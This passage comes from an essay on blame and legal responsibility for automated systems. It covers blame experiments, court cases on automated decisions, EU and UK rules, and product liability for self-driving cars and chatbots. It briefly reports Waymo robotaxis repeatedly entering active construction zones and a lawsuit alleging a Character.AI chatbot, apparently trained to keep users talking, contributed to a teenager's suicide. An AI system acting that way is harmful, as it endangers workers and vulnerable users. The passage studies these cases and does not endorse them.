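In some stories, only one driver makes a mistake, by wrongly taking over and steering into the pedestrian. In the first study, with 786 people, making the mistake raised a driver's rating for blame and causal responsibility by 64 points out of 100, with hardly any difference between human and machine drivers. In other stories, one driver steers towards the pedestrian and the other fails to intervene. The human's rating was then about 17 points higher than the machine's. This gap varied a good deal across the later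 studies, and was only 2.6 points in the largest, which had 2,000 people.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), which reports an experiment with mock jurors, contrasts this with an earlier finding that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. But that finding compares a machine and a human driving separate cars, whereas Awad and Levine's readers judged a human and a machine in the same car. Their second study shows that this difference matters. A fully automated car that failed to avoid the pedestrian scored 76, while the machine scored 60 with a human as backup and 49 with a human in charge. People can therefore blame a machine heavily when it drives alone and less when a human could have prevented the crash.

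*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) seems to contradict Awad and Levine more directly, but only on cases in which both parties are at fault. Its three studies, with 628 people, covered driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, human or machine, which agrees with Awad and Levine's results for a single mistake. Even when both parties are at fault, the two papers give them different roles. Awad and Levine's second driver is supposed to watch the first, while the parties in *Who's to Blame?* act independently. The more blame one of these parties got, the less the other did.

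Newer experiments cover cases in which nobody knows who made the mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, described a two-member bank team that had, for example, discriminated against loan applicants. One member was human, and the other was either another human or an AI. Across four studies with about 1,800 people, participants rated the first member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher out of 100 when the partner was an AI. The difference appeared even when they had to imagine being that person, although people usually like to shift blame away from themselves.

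Nyilasy and colleagues trace the effect to perceived autonomy. Readers thought the AI had less freedom to act than a human partner would have had, and this belief statistically accounted for the extra responsibility, while how much of a mind they thought the AI had did not. This is compatible with people blaming an AI that visibly chose to rob a bank, because readers are told in that story that nobody else chose the method.

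Longin and colleagues found an apparently opposite effect: people held drivers *less* responsible when an AI was active. They compared drivers who had AI help with drivers who had none, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. Both results can hold if an AI takes some responsibility off the person working with it, but less than another human would.

Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* suggests that people absolve machines because they don't yet see an AI-controlled car as an independent agent that can "decide freely". This doesn't easily explain why people blamed the machine about as much as a human in stories where only the machine made a mistake. However, Awad and Levine asked some readers about the car and others about the company that made it, and their main analysis combines the two. A high blame score for "the machine" could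 therefore reflect anger at the company, which people can feel without believing that the car decided anything.

### What these judgements can show

In 2012, University of Washington researchers had 40 students play a scavenger hunt with a human-like robot called Robovie. Each student found at least seven objects, enough to win $20, but Robovie insisted they had found only five. Most of them argued with it, and some accused it of cheating. Afterwards, 65% said Robovie was at least partly to blame.

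A researcher hidden in another room was operating the robot, so if anyone decided to deny the students their prize, it was that researcher. The researchers had set out to deceive the students, so the students' answers were understandable, but those answers are not evidence that Robovie decided anything. Readers of vignettes are in a similar position, because they know only what the experimenter has written about the machine, and that description often says the machine decides.

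A blame rating doesn't measure whether someone made a decision. A father who forgets to collect his daughter from school deserves some blame, but he didn't decide to leave her there. A driver can also decide to brake without deserving blame. When the word "autonomous" raises a machine's blame rating by a third of a point, readers may think the machine made a choice, or only that no human was in control at the time.

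Stuart and Kneer accept that people can be wrong to blame machines. But they argue that blame is a social practice and that public opinion often decides who is blameworthy, so if enough people blame machines, this will eventually matter morally and legally. Widespread blame may well affect what juries do, but it is less clear that it could make a machine blameworthy. In 1386 a court in Normandy had a sow executed for killing a child, and the town's approval, even if unanimous, would not show that the sow deserved it.

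People's judgements are better evidence about what the word "decide" means than about whether a particular machine decides, because the meaning of an ordinary word depends on how people use it. Suppose most people said a machine had decided whenever its instructions left the method open, and still said so after learning exactly how it worked. A philosopher who claimed that "decision" just means a mechanism we can't follow would then be wrong about the word. Whether a particular machine fits the word would still depend on facts about the machine.

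To get such evidence, experimenters would need to ask about decisions directly. They could explain how each of the four braking controllers works, without using "decide", "choose" or "autonomous", and then ask which of them decided to brake. They could then change one marker at a time, for example by limiting version C, the trained network, to two outputs, and see whether the answers changed.

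## When courts and statutes say that a machine has decided

Judges often have to rule on whether something was a decision, regardless of how philosophers and psychologists define the word. They do so for a particular purpose, such as settling whether a taxpayer can rely on a letter. The same output can therefore count as a decision in one branch of law and not in another, without either court being wrong.

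### A tax letter that no official had read

In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Pintarich then received a letter in a Deputy Commissioner's name, agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. This was described as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest, so the office seemed to have waived about A$318,000. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later refused to waive most of the interest.

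The official handling the request had typed some details into a computer template, which generated and sent the letter. He hadn't read the letter or meant it to deal with the interest. He also wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive so much.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia held by two to one that nobody had decided to waive the interest. The majority said such a decision required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. They found that nobody had reached the conclusion expressed in the letter. They accepted that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich and that the result might seem unfair, but thought such mix-ups would be rare.

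Justice Kerr dissented. Officials can't normally disown a decision by saying they meant something else, and a court order is still a decision even if it doesn't reflect the judge's intention. Kerr would have asked whether the official's conduct was within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. Government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, so Kerr thought that the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static" and doubted that such cases would stay rare.

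The template could hardly have decided anything. Kerr compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong and the official signs without checking. The case therefore doesn't settle whether software that assesses waiver requests itself makes decisions. But a court that applied the majority's test to such software might find that the software had refused 10,000 requests without making any decisions, however carefully it had weighed each one. The majority left some room to avoid this result by accepting that their general statement might not suit every issue.

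None of the three markers matters under the majority's test. A machine with more outputs, or one that had learned its behaviour, would no more count as deciding than the template did, unless its processing counted as mental.

Australian legislators have addressed this problem in some areas by specifying whose decision a computer's output is. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, for example, a decision that a computer program makes under an official arrangement counts as the department Secretary's. This resembles the argument that a thermostat's switching is the engineer's decision, but the Act assigns the decision to an office-holder, who need not have modelled the system.

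More recent legislation is mainly about disclosure. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act requires organisations to state in their privacy policies whether they use personal information in computer programs that make, or contribute substantially to, decisions with significant effects on people. The amendment doesn't change what counts as a decision to waive tax interest. In 2023 a royal commission recommended considering a general legal framework for automated government decisions, after the "Robodebt" scheme had wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. The government consulted on such a framework in 2024.

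### What the programmer knew

A private lender that sent Pintarich the same letter might well have been bound by it, because contract law mostly goes by what people wrote and did, not by what they privately thought. Pintarich tried to argue that he had a contract with the tax office, but the court refused to consider this because he hadn't raised it at trial. Some contract rules do depend on what a party knew, and these are hard to apply when computers do the trading.

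B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine. The program based its prices on other orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had included a fallback price in case there were too few orders. That price was 10 bitcoin for 1 ether, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update them in its own trading program, which placed most of the market-making orders. As the remaining orders ran out, the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans. It bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now Boonen's fallback price. B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have fetched about 12 bitcoin at the usual rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

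Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake. In Singapore, a court can undo a contract if one party made a serious mistake about its terms and the other knew. If the other party didn't know but should have, the court can undo the contract only if that party also behaved improperly. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until after they had happened.

In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court held that the programs had "no mind of their own" and compared them to a kitchen blender. The relevant knowledge was therefore what the programmer, Boonen, knew when he wrote the code. He had wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, not to exploit other people's mistakes, so Quoine's defence failed.

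On appeal, the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) agreed that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, but extended the period considered up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise, a trader who discovered that a program was profiting from other people's errors could simply leave it running. The majority asked whether the programmer had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the price, and had meant to take advantage of this. They found that Boonen had not. They also held that the customers had been mistaken only about whether the exchange would work properly, not about the terms of the contracts. That finding alone could have defeated at least part of Quoine's defence.

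Lord Mance dissented. The morning after the trades, Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought the court should ask how a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have understood the trades, and he thought any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. The majority found it artificial to imagine a person reviewing the trades, because both sides had chosen to trade without one.

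Both courts emphasised that the programs were deterministic, but a trained network can be deterministic too. Boonen's state of mind was informative because he had typed in the number 10 and could explain why. But if a network trained to make money had learned to quote 10 bitcoin whenever there were few other orders, because this had occasionally worked in training, its programmer might know nothing about the price, let alone have a reason for it.

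The Court of Appeal also described B2C2's program as unable to develop its own responses to varying conditions, which is closer to the distinction between hand-coded and learned behaviour. The trial judge expected the law on knowledge to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own. So if the *Quoine* test follows any of the three markers, that marker is learning.

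Extending the relevant period helps with learned policies, because a firm may find out after launch what its network does. Mance's test would go further, since it applies equally to a network and a hand-written rule. But it would make traders less certain that an automated deal will stand, though Mance would have cancelled these trades only because the error was obvious and cancelling them harmed no third party.

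### A credit score that lenders rely on

European data-protection law treats decisions from the point of view of the person affected. In a case before the EU's Court of Justice, a lender had refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave OQ a poor credit score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

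The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's argument that it hadn't decided anything could have left a gap in this protection. The lender could say that a member of its staff had made the decision, and only SCHUFA could explain the score, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

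In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan.

This test depends on how heavily lenders rely on the score, not on how the machine works. SCHUFA could have calculated the score with a neural network or a page of arithmetic. The number of possible scores doesn't matter either, since a lender might reject everyone who scores below a certain number. If lenders began to treat the score as a minor consideration, the same calculation would no longer count as a decision.

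Reliance on a machine's output changes what happens to the applicant, so it is less odd for a legal test to depend on reliance than to say that a car's decisions become mere mechanism once its maker publishes an explanation, though the two may sound equally odd. Similarly, in Utah's acne pilot, the same AI output is a suggestion at one stage and a prescription at another.

The ruling is vague about how much reliance is required. A lender that follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 clearly draws strongly on it, but one that follows it in 70 might be reaching the same conclusions from other evidence. A human signature shouldn't matter if the person signing always follows the score.

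Opacity here affects what the applicant can demand, but not whether a decision was made. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile-phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

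### Inference in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system partly by how it works. The system must be machine-based, operate with some autonomy, and infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so a network that no longer learns can qualify. The Act's preamble excludes systems that carry out operations automatically using rules defined only by people.

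In the EU's AI Act, a decision is one of several types of output. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 associate decisions with full automation, where the output takes effect without a person stepping in. On that reading, a SCHUFA credit score that a loan officer looks at would be a prediction, although the Court of Justice can treat it as a decision under the GDPR.

The guidelines also exclude some programs that many people would call AI. One of their examples is a chess program that searches through possible moves and evaluates positions with heuristics instead of learning from data. Such a program can compare a vast number of lines of play and beat most human players. But the definition includes a small network trained to recognise spam and not this program, so the test doesn't depend on complexity.

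The guidelines also include some systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded, such as early expert systems for medical diagnosis, so the test isn't simply whether the system learned. It is hard to see why only the diagnostic systems should count as inferring. If they infer because nobody wrote down the diagnosis for each patient, the chess program would seem to infer too, because nobody wrote down its move for each position.

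Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars because they have separate approval rules, but its definition can still be applied to the braking controllers. Version A falls outside the definition. Version B probably does too, because people wrote its weights and its method of comparing options. Versions C and D fall within it. The definition would also cover the ACAS Xu network, but perhaps not the collision-avoidance table that the network was trained to copy.

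This test and the one in SCHUFA can give different results. If a bank's scorecard only adds up points according to rules that the bank's analysts wrote, it probably isn't an AI system, but its scores could still be automated decisions about borrowers. A learned program that recommends films is an AI system, but its suggestions rarely affect anyone enough to count as decisions under the GDPR.

### Traffic offences without a driver

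In September 2025 a police officer in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn. According to AutoSpies, the officer couldn't issue a ticket because state traffic law applied only to human drivers. Since 1 July 2026 police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead (California DMV, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

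*Vehicle Code section 38752*, as reproduced by Public.Law, refers to an alleged violation "by an autonomous vehicle while the autonomous technology is engaged", so on this wording the car commits the violation. The company receives a notice, which must give the date, time, place and number plate but doesn't have to name a driver.

The police can usually establish a traffic violation from the car's movements alone, without showing that the car decided anything. A person who drives through a red light while daydreaming has still committed an offence. An offence like reckless driving would be harder to apply, because in California it requires wilful or wanton disregard for safety. A court would have to decide whose state of mind to examine, as in *Quoine*, and if the driving policy was learned, there might be no programmer who had considered the manoeuvre.

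California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) avoided that problem when it restricted Waymo in November 2026. Three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol traffic break. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that on 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways by restricting its deployment and testing permits. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV cited an imminent hazard from "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and no cars collided in the Highway 101 incidents.

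The repeated danger to construction workers was enough for the DMV to act, whether the cars had failed to recognise the closure or had recognised it and driven in anyway. Waymo's engineers need to know which happened, because the first fault requires better detection and the second requires a change in how the cars respond.

The order also differs from a penalty for one bad choice because it covers cars that had never entered a construction zone. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake, so it makes sense to restrict the whole fleet, whereas a human driver who ignores the cones gives little reason to take away another driver's licence. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. The company also paused freeway rides in its other markets, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

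Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out more fully who answers for the driving. The government says it aims to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no person is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. To be authorised, it must also be able to do this safely and legally. A shuttle with hand-written rules could meet these conditions on a simple enough route. A car would not be travelling autonomously if its driver had to keep watching the road, even if it used a sophisticated learned policy.

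Under the Act, a vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would have been an offence, or led to a penalty charge, had a person been driving. The regulator can then act against the company responsible for the vehicle's self-driving, including by fining it or withdrawing authorisation. Who compensates an injured pedestrian is a separate matter and may depend on whether the vehicle was defective.

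Some authorised cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person who sits in the vehicle and could take over the driving. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, she will generally be immune from prosecution for it. But if the car signals her to take over and she ignores it, her immunity ends when the time allowed runs out. From then on she can be prosecuted for how the car is driven, even if the same software is still controlling it.

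## Product liability: treating the choice as a defect

A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car can usually claim compensation without proving that the car decided anything. Under product liability law, the producer of a defective product must pay for the harm the defect causes. This liability is often strict, so the claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the car braked too late, she can argue that its braking system was defective, and the court can examine the system much as it would examine a ladder that collapsed. If she argues that the design was bad, the court assesses the manufacturer's choice to sell this braking system instead of a safer one, rather than any choice by the car.

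### Manufacturing, design and warnings

American lawyers usually sort defects into three kinds, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, defined in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* in 1998:

- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was.
- It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving that design out made the product unreasonably dangerous.
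- It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving them out made the product unreasonably dangerous.

Version A of the braking controller, the fixed rule, could have any of these defects. It should brake when the time to collision falls below 1.4 seconds. If a fault on the production line gives one car a threshold of 0.4 seconds, that car has a manufacturing defect. If the engineers chose 0.4 seconds for every car, the design is probably defective. If the sensor can't detect pedestrians at night and the manual omits this, the car may have a warning defect. Boeing's decision to leave MCAS out of the 737 MAX pilots' manual raises the same issue.

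Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. The consumer-expectations test asks whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. It works well for a car that accelerates by itself in a car park, but few consumers know how hard a car should brake for a pedestrian when another car is close behind. California's Supreme Court held in 1994 that juries should use the test only where everyday experience is enough to answer the question. The risk-utility test compares the harm that an alternative design would prevent with its disadvantages, such as higher cost or reduced usefulness. States differ over which test they use, and some use both.

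### A $40 sensor

Suppose that version A would be safer with an extra sensor, which adds $40 to the cost of each car. For every 100,000 cars sold, the existing design leads to three serious injuries and the safer one would lead to one. If each injury costs $2.5 million, the expected saving per car, in dollars, is

$$\frac{3-1}{100{,}000} \times 2{,}500{,}000 = 50.$$

The manufacturer saved $40 a car by leaving out a sensor that would have prevented $50 of harm per car, which points to a design defect. Over 100,000 cars, it saved $4 million and caused $5 million of harm.

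The result is sensitive to the figures. If an injury costs $1.9 million, the sensor saves only $38 per car and the cheaper design passes. The cheaper design also passes if the sensor sometimes mistakes a shadow for a person and the sudden braking causes one serious rear-end injury per 200,000 cars. That adds $12.50 of harm per car and reduces the net saving to $37.50. A court that works through these figures does much the same calculation as version B, the optimiser, but for a whole product line instead of one emergency. The claimant must also show that the sensor would have prevented or reduced her own injury.

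### A design that nobody drew

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, so the test needs a plan to compare the product with. Every car with version C, the trained network, carries an identical copy, and if one copy is corrupted, that car has a manufacturing defect. The test is hard to apply if all the copies brake late for people in wheelchairs, because nobody drew up a plan for the numbers inside the network. No car departs from the intended design if that means the network as it came out of training, but every collision is a departure if it means "don't hit pedestrians".

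German lawyers have a similar dispute about ordinary software. Lerch says the law professor Gerhard Wagner counts only faulty copies as manufacturing defects, because a bug in the code affects every unit. Lerch replies that code that doesn't match its written specification is like a part that doesn't match its blueprint, though he leaves the question open. The classification matters because a claimant can prove a manufacturing defect by showing the mismatch, while the court must weigh risks and costs to find a design defect.

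Design defects are difficult in a different way, because the effect of an alternative design can be hard to prove. An alternative to version A might be a different threshold, and anyone can calculate what the car would then have done. An alternative to version C might be different training data, such as more images of children, whom some pedestrian detectors miss more often than adults. To show that this would have prevented a crash, an expert might have to retrain the network and replay the scene. Training usually involves some randomness, so one successful replay proves little, and the new network might do worse elsewhere. The effect of a hand-written safeguard, such as a five-minute limit on waiting in Matthias's lift example, is often easier to prove.

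Warnings pose a simpler problem. A manufacturer can't describe a failure it hasn't found. A general warning such as "may not recognise unusual road users" gives a driver little to act on, and the person in the wheelchair never sees it.

These difficulties might give manufacturers a reason to prefer learned policies. In 2012 Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor argued that the risk-utility test would nearly always go against the maker of a self-driving car, because changing code costs very little compared with a death. Mark Geistfeld objected that this argument applies only to rules that people wrote, such as an instruction to stop at stop signs. A learned policy has no faulty line to correct, so the court should ask whether the manufacturer tested it enough before selling it. Lerch accepts the distinction but worries that it could cause "a race to the bottom", because a manufacturer that writes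 rules has to get them right, while one that trains a network has only to show adequate testing. He proposes that manufacturers should write explicit rules for any safety feature that the law requires. For example, German law requires a driverless vehicle to put itself into a minimal-risk state if it could continue only by breaking traffic rules.

This contrast between coding and training is probably too sharp. A bug may be expensive to find even if it is cheap to correct, and Lerch doubts whether the risk-utility test counts the cost of finding it. Engineers can also correct learned behaviour without editing the numbers, as Julian and colleagues did when they changed the training of their collision-avoidance networks. It is unclear which standard would apply to the code that Boniol and colleagues generated from collision-avoidance tables, since no programmer wrote it.

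### Comparing the car with a driver

Some claimants avoid the search for a design by treating the car as a driver. In December 2017 a Chevrolet Bolt that General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was testing in San Francisco began to change lanes, then moved back and collided with Oscar Nilsson's motorcycle. In *Nilsson v General Motors*, filed the next month, Nilsson alleged that the car itself had driven negligently, instead of claiming a product defect. The parties settled in 2018, so no court ruled on whether a car can be negligent.

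In an ordinary negligence case, a court compares the driver's conduct with that of a careful person, whether or not the driver was doing her best. A car could fail the same comparison without having a mind. Ryan Abbott defended this approach in his 2018 article "The Reasonable Computer". He proposed that courts should judge a system's actions under negligence rather than strict liability once its supplier shows that it is generally safer than a reasonable person. Eventually, he thought, courts should hold human drivers to the standard of a reasonable computer.

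A court could instead compare the car with the best similar system, or judge it by its overall record. Suppose careful human drivers would have 100 crashes over a certain distance and a company's fleet has 20. Careful drivers would also have had 12 of those 20, but would easily have avoided the other eight. The best rival fleet would have had 15.

| Standard | Crashes the company pays for |
|---|---|
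| A careful human driver in the same situation | 8 |
| The best similar system | 5, if anyone can tell which they are |
| The fleet's overall record against human drivers | None |

Comparing a system with a human driver identifies the errors that look foolish to people, but it excuses the other 12, even if better engineering would have prevented some of them. Comparing it with the best system raises the standard as technology improves. But this would put every manufacturer except one at fault, and the best system in cities may not be the best on motorways.

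Geistfeld prefers a test close to the overall record. In 2017 he proposed that a self-driving system should count as reasonably safe if tests before sale show it to be at least twice as safe as human drivers. The company in the example would pass easily. But the people hurt in the eight avoidable crashes would get no compensation for a bad design, and the company would have less reason to prevent similar crashes. An overall record can also hide who is at risk. Early airbags, for example, saved mostly drivers but killed mostly children.

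### The perfection tax

If "don't crash" counts as the intended design of a self-driving car, the law may penalise safety measures. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate at certain sensor readings, so a bag that does so and still injures someone has not departed from its design. But engineers often specify an AI safety measure by the outcome it should prevent, such as a crash or a harmful message. Every failure then departs from the intended design and is a manufacturing defect, for which the manufacturer is strictly liable, however careful it was. Critics call this a "perfection tax", because the manufacturer pays whenever its safety measure fails, even if the measure greatly reduces harm.

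One reply to this argument is that a product's design is different from its maker's aim. Brake makers also want cars to stop in time, but nobody treats every collision as a manufacturing defect in the brakes. This reply removes the extra liability, but it also means that a learned policy can almost never have a manufacturing defect unless someone copies it wrongly.

The critics would go back to judging defects by what consumers expect. If a manufacturer has warned people that the system sometimes fails, they don't expect perfection, so a failure alone doesn't prove a defect. This reasoning fits a passenger who has read the warning better than a pedestrian who hasn't.

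The tax may exist and still do little damage. Suppose that, without emergency braking, 100,000 cars would seriously injure 10 pedestrians at $2.5 million each. Drivers' insurers would pay $250 per car. With emergency braking, the cars injure four, and the manufacturer pays for all of them, at $100 per car. It can add that to the price, and buyers still gain if their premiums fall by $250 and the equipment costs less than $150. The tax does harm if premiums don't fall, or if legal costs and punitive damages push the manufacturer's bill far above $100. Carmakers kept their pledge to fit automatic emergency braking despite the fear of liability, but courts were not treating every failure to brake as a manufacturing defect.

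### Benavides v Tesla

The best-known American verdict on driver assistance concerned limits a manufacturer had left out. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

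Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing-defect claim before trial, which left the claims about design and warnings. The claimants argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and should have done more to check that they were paying attention. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. Neither side's case depended on whether Autopilot had decided to keep going. The claimants' alternative design consisted largely of simple rules about where and when the system would work, however sophisticated the system was.

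In August 2025 jurors found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), they awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in the summer of 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups asked the court to reject a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The dispute is about what to compare the car with. If no rival fits a safeguard, its absence looks less like a defect, but a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although most tugs didn't carry them. The attorneys general of Florida,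 Alabama and Georgia also sided with Tesla (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If the court upholds liability, the attorneys general want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million on the sums the jury awarded.

### Garcia v Character Technologies

Unlike a braking controller, which applies force to the wheels, a chatbot produces words, which American law may protect as speech. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She argued, among other things, that the Character.AI app was a defective product.

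In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

The distinction is clear for an age check, which works the same way whatever the characters talk about. It is less clear for training, because training a chatbot to keep people talking is a design choice that also affects the wording of every reply. To prove that the training was defective, a claimant will probably have to quote the conversations.

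No higher court will resolve this in Garcia's case if the settlement holds. In January 2026 the court dismissed the lawsuit after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies agreed in principle to settle several similar lawsuits at the same time. Fortune (2026) reports that they did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability.

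### The new European directive

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law with software in mind. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new law applies a single test instead of dividing defects into three kinds. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider all the circumstances.

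Software now counts as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts must consider, among other circumstances, the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A recital in the directive's explanatory preamble adds that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. Matthias argued that it is unjust to hold makers responsible for what they can't predict. The directive makes them pay anyway, though having to pay is not the same as being to blame. The directive wouldn't help the executive who missed his meeting, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all.

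Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer’s liability for continuous product learning*, notes that the directive doesn't set different levels of liability for different degrees of autonomy. He argues that the provision on learning should apply only to systems that change after sale, which he identifies with generative AI. That seems to be the wrong group, since developers usually freeze a language model's weights before release, while a learning thermostat keeps adapting after sale even though it isn't generative AI.

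The manufacturer's continuing control matters more than how much the product learns. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update within its control, and the ability to supply updates counts as control. The maker of a connected thermostat could therefore be liable for something the device learned in a customer's house. However, claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, which Izquierdo Grau considers unsuitable for products that keep changing. If a thermostat went on sale in 2027 and learned in 2038 to let a house freeze, a claim would normally be too late.

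Complexity does directly affect what claimants must prove. They must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume the defect, the link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove them. Someone injured by version C will probably need this presumption, while someone injured by version A may not, because an expert can read version A's rule. Opacity can therefore shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer, but it doesn't turn the network's output into a decision. Courts also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

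The directive partly settles the dispute over standards of comparison. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. But if a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to do so. That rule would apply to emergency braking and comes close to the perfection tax, although the failure is only one of many circumstances they must consider.

Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under their control. Lerch, who wrote about an earlier draft, expects courts to treat any bug in hand-written code as discoverable. The maker of a network might have a better chance of using this defence, because no one can test the network in every situation. Countries can exclude the defence, so the outcome may depend on where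 the claimant sues.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The national laws will differ. Finland will continue to exclude the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany allows it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden also propose wording that might make the presumptions easier to obtain than the directive's "excessive difficulties" wording does, and Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

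The directive does not cover some harms. A woman wrongly rejected for a job by a hiring system loses income but suffers no injury or damage to her property or data, so she has to rely on other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. By late October the Parliament's centrist groups were divided over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member compared AI with ordinary products, saying that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in your house.

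## Who answers for what the controller did

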